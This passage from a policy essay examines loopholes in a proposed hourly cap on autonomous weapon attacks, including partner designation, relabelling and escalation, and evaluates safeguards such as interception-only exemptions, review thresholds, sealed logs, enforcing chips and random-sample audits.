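If the exemption covers protecting partners, it also covers other people's battles. A force that was not under fire could designate a front-line militia as a partner and respond to every shot at the militia. The militia could start more fights to get more air support, and the force's operators could truthfully report each response as defensive.

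An officer can relabel attacks in the log without the enemy doing anything. Suppose a force has made eight counted attacks in the past half hour, and an officer reclassifies five of them as defensive. The count falls to three, so the force may make seven more before it reaches the cap of ten, for a total of fifteen. An officer who knowingly enters a false label breaks the rule, but "hostile intent" is vague enough that an officer could often find an honest argument for the change.

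These routes are more dangerous if both sides have the same exemption. Each exempt strike is a hostile act that the other side can answer with another exempt strike, so the exchange could continue without either side reaching its cap. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional future in which militaries program "red lines" into enormous drone fleets, and each automatic response triggers another until the war kills almost everyone. That ending is extreme, but two small forces whose responses don't count toward their caps could start the same kind of exchange.

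### Exempting only interceptions

The most effective fix is to exempt only the interception of objects in flight toward a defended site, and to define a site as a crewed ship or base that the force has registered in advance. In the patrol example, exempt strikes fall from sixty an hour to zero, because radars are not in flight and drones do not count as sites. Strikes on launchers and command posts also lose their exemption. Partners are still protected, but only against weapons heading for a registered ship or base.

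Limiting autonomous weapons to military equipment would not have this effect. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restore such a limit from earlier drafts. The limit is meant to protect civilians, since a tank will probably still be military when a weapon hits it, while a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry commuters by the afternoon. But the ICRC's examples of military equipment include both missiles and military radars, so all sixty radar strikes would still be allowed.

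Exempting interceptions from the cap doesn't prevent mistakes or provocation. Software could mistake an airliner for a missile, and the attack would be exempt until somebody corrected the record. A captain could also sail close to a hostile coast and wait for missiles, though this matters less than under the original rule because the exempt response would destroy only the missiles, not targets on shore.

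The phrase "in flight" puts defenders who face other threats at a disadvantage, because it leaves out torpedoes, explosive boats and soldiers attacking a base on foot. Drafters could exempt fire at anything moving toward the site, but that would also exempt fire at a fishing boat heading toward a warship. Naming the additional weapons, such as torpedoes, would be safer, although the drafters would have to update the list as weapons changed.

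### A fixed radius

A different limit would exempt defensive fire only within a set distance of a defended site. The experts' draft of December 2025 included "a defined perimeter" for autonomous weapons but did not give a size. Any single radius would be a compromise, because the time it gives defenders depends on the missile's speed. With a radius of 20 kilometers, they would have 20 seconds against a missile flying at one kilometer per second and 80 seconds against one flying at 250 meters per second. With a radius of 100 kilometers, they would have 100 and 400 seconds.

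The larger circle gives people more time to react, but can also cover much of the opponent's territory. The Strait of Hormuz is so narrow that a 100-kilometer circle around any ship in it would cover part of Iran's coast. The circle also moves with the ship, so a captain could bring a coastal radar inside the exempt area by sailing closer. Fixing the circle to a point on the map would prevent this, but only bases could use a fixed circle.

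A radius alone would therefore stop exempt strikes deep inside another country but not those near a border or coast. It works better together with the limit to interceptions, where it would mainly prevent the operators of a distant battery from claiming to defend a ship that the missile was never likely to reach.

### Counting defensive fire separately

The force could also count its exempt attacks and require human review when the count became unusually high. Suppose a commander outside the unit must review the situation once there have been forty in an hour. Under the original broad exemption, the drone patrol would reach that threshold after forty minutes. If further strikes then had to wait for approval, the patrol could make at most forty exempt attacks in the hour instead of sixty.

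This safeguard doesn't require anyone to decide what "defensive" means. An officer who relabels an attack only moves it from one count to the other. Similarly, the Soviet Union could keep its coastal tanks in 1991 only by giving up tanks elsewhere. But operators could learn to stay just below the threshold. At 39 exempt strikes an hour, they could make 936 in a day without anyone outside the unit having to review them.

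The main problem would come in a real mass attack, when the force would reach the threshold within minutes and the commander would have the least time to review anything. The drafters must therefore decide what happens if nobody answers. The site may be lost if all firing stops, but if all firing continues, the threshold only serves as a warning. A sensible default would let interceptions continue and stop every other kind of exempt fire. The drafters should base the threshold on exercises and past attacks, because one that the force crosses every day would teach commanders to approve without looking.

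### Making the claimant prove it

Under the original rule, an attack is exempt as soon as the force calls it defensive. The government could instead count every attack unless the force later proved that it was defensive. The International Court of Justice required the United States to prove this about its attacks on Iranian oil platforms. Suppose a force claims 60 exempt strikes but can prove that only 15 were defensive. The government would deduct the other 45 from the force's future allowance, using up four and a half hours of it.

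This gives operators a reason to keep good records, because missing evidence would count against them. But it does not fix a definition that is too broad. The drone patrol could produce sixty genuine recordings of radars locking on to its drones, and all sixty strikes would pass. The penalty also comes after the damage, so a commander who expected to win in the first hour might accept it.

As under the court's test, an honest defender could suffer if an attack destroyed the evidence. Sensor data could also reveal a radar's range to an enemy, and the force might rather lose part of its allowance than publish the data. These problems are a good reason to let a cleared reviewer examine the evidence in private, but not to accept the claim without evidence.

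### Sealed logs

A sealed log makes it hard to change a label afterward. Before a weapon fires, its software records the time, the sensor data, the label and how much of the allowance remains. It computes a short code from that entry and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry would alter every code that followed. The force deposits the latest code with an outside body every few minutes. That body cannot read the entries, but it can later tell whether someone has changed them.

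In the relabeling example, the officer could no longer reduce the count from eight attacks to three without leaving a record of the change. Corrections are necessary because first reports are often wrong, so the officer could still add one, but the original label would remain visible beside it.

Researchers have proposed hardware that could also enforce a limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a chip that checks a mission plan's limits before each maneuver of an uncrewed system. Its example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. If the drone loses contact, its authority ends at the limits in the plan, and the chip sends its records when contact returns. A similar chip could count autonomous attacks toward a cap of ten, even while an enemy was jamming the radio.

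*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adapting secure devices designed for AI chips for use in military drones. It warns that if the devices only verify what a drone does, a government could stop the verification and break its commitments at any moment. Devices that enforce the rules would give stronger guarantees. Under a cap of ten attacks, a chip should therefore be able to block the eleventh as well as record it.

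A sealed log can still contain false entries. If the software mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat, the log will record a missile boat. A tamper-proof record of the *Maddox*'s sonar reports would have been just as wrong as the reports. Operators could also use weapons that keep no log, so inspectors would need to compare the logged shots with the number of missiles missing from the force's stocks.

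Governments may resist even the principle that autonomous weapons should be traceable and explainable. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep that requirement, but the final report, adopted in September, left out both terms. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Türkiye stated for the record that the report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. Reviewers may therefore have to work from sensor recordings and labels without seeing the software that produced them.

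### Checking a random sample

A force that made sixty exempt strikes an hour would produce 1,440 records in a day, more than a small team could study carefully. Reviewers could examine a random sample instead. If a share *m* of the records is mislabeled, the chance that one randomly chosen record is correct is 1 − *m*. For *n* records, the chance of finding at least one mislabeled record is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*

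If 5 percent of records are mislabeled, the chance *P* that 60 checks find at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. The total number of records barely affects this result as long as the sample is a small part of them, so 60 checks would work almost as well for 14,400 records as for 1,440.

The calculation assumes that a reviewer who opens a mislabeled record will recognize it. If the reviewer recognizes only a share *r* of them, *m* in the formula becomes *m* × *r*, and the chance of detection falls:

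| Records mislabeled | Reviewer recognizes all | Reviewer recognizes half | Reviewer recognizes one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 45% |
| 2% | 70% | 45% | 21% |
| 1% | 45% | 26% | 11% |

A reviewer who recognizes half the false labels would need about 119 checks to get back to 95 percent. How many a reviewer recognizes depends largely on how the exemption is worded. A reviewer can compare "in flight toward a registered base" with a radar track, but people could disagree about whether almost any record shows "hostile intent". Narrow wording therefore makes the review more effective, as well as reducing the number of exempt attacks.

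Reviewers also object to some correct records. If they do this for 2 percent of correct records, a sample of sixty will lead to about one wrong objection, and it will also contain three mislabeled records. Reviewers who find one suspicious record should therefore draw a larger sample before anyone accuses a commander of cheating.

Random checks are better at catching steady abuse than a short burst of it. If 1 percent of each day's records are mislabeled, sixty checks a day have a 45 percent chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 95 percent chance within five days. But if a force files 43,200 records in a month and mislabels sixty, all in one night, a sample of sixty from the whole month has about an 8 percent chance of including any of them. Sixty wrongful strikes in a night could start a war, so reviewers should take extra samples from periods when the force had nearly used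 up its ten attacks. Outsiders should choose the records, and only after the log is sealed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which is about large-scale AI, not weapons, points out that someone trying to avoid detection would exploit the part of a verification system least likely to catch them. A 95 percent chance of finding a false label does little good if operators can fly unregistered drones with a 10 percent chance of discovery. The paper also notes that whistleblower programs are widely applicable. An officer who saw a colleague change labels, or knew about the unregistered drones, could report evidence that no sample would contain.

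Reviewers would also need to know how often the software mislabels objects when nobody is cheating. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends international standards for validating AI-enabled weapons and says the standards must change as the weapons do. Tests under such standards could give reviewers an expected error rate, so a much higher rate in the field would stand out.

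Finding independent reviewers may be the hardest part. A government at war won't open its logs to its enemy. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* reports that Russia's delegate argued at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states should decide for themselves how to control these weapons. A parliamentary auditor or a close ally is more realistic and could see secret sensor data, but would be less independent than a foreign inspector.

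### Whether a narrow exemption fails in a mass attack

With the more useful safeguards added, the rule might read:

> A force may make up to ten autonomous attacks in any hour without fresh approval. Intercepting a weapon in flight toward a registered crewed ship or base does not count toward this limit. After forty interceptions in an hour, a commander outside the unit must review them, and interception continues in the meantime.

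Defenders could object that interception alone may not save them. Suppose an opponent has 40 mobile launchers with eight missiles each, or 320 missiles, and a base has 200 interceptors. Even if every interceptor hits, 120 missiles will get through. The base can prevent this by destroying fifteen launchers before they fire. The cap lets autonomous weapons destroy only ten, which leaves 240 missiles, 40 more than the base can intercept. If approval to destroy the other five launchers comes too late, those 40 missiles will hit the base because of the cap.

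Singapore's delegate similarly told the UN experts in 2026 that wording which seemed to require constant human control would be unworkable in air defense. This is convincing for interceptors, which the revised rule leaves free to fire. It is less convincing for attacks on launchers, which usually stay in place for minutes, although some would escape while an officer was deciding.

The cap also allows an eleventh attack if a person approves it, and one approval could cover the five launchers that the base still needs to destroy. The staff could prepare by selecting particular launchers in advance, since attacks on targets that people have selected do not count toward the cap. A commander on the base could have the authority to approve more attacks, so that the defenders would not have to wait if the link to headquarters were jammed.

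A government might go further and raise the limit automatically when, say, fifty missiles were in the air. That would help in the worst case, but operators could stretch the definition of such an attack to get the higher limit, and a false radar picture could allow many more attacks when a mistake would be most dangerous. If the government wants this option, the higher limit should also be a fixed number and should expire within an hour.

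An essay in Lawfare proposes the opposite approach, a binding rule that a responsible and accountable human must control each attack. This amounts to a cap of zero, with no exemption that could be misused. But the rule has to define "control" for an interceptor that fires within seconds. If switching on the battery counts as control, the rule allows much the same interceptions as the narrow exemption. If a person must approve each shot, Singapore's objection applies.

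The narrow exemption would still leave some forces exposed. A group of drones that had lost contact with its operators could not get approval for an eleventh attack, and the enemy might destroy it. That could lose a battle, but it would not kill a crew. A government that could not accept the risk would do better to raise the cap than to widen the exemption. A cap of thirty allows thirty unapproved attacks in an hour, while the drone patrol could make seventy under a cap of ten with the wider exemption.
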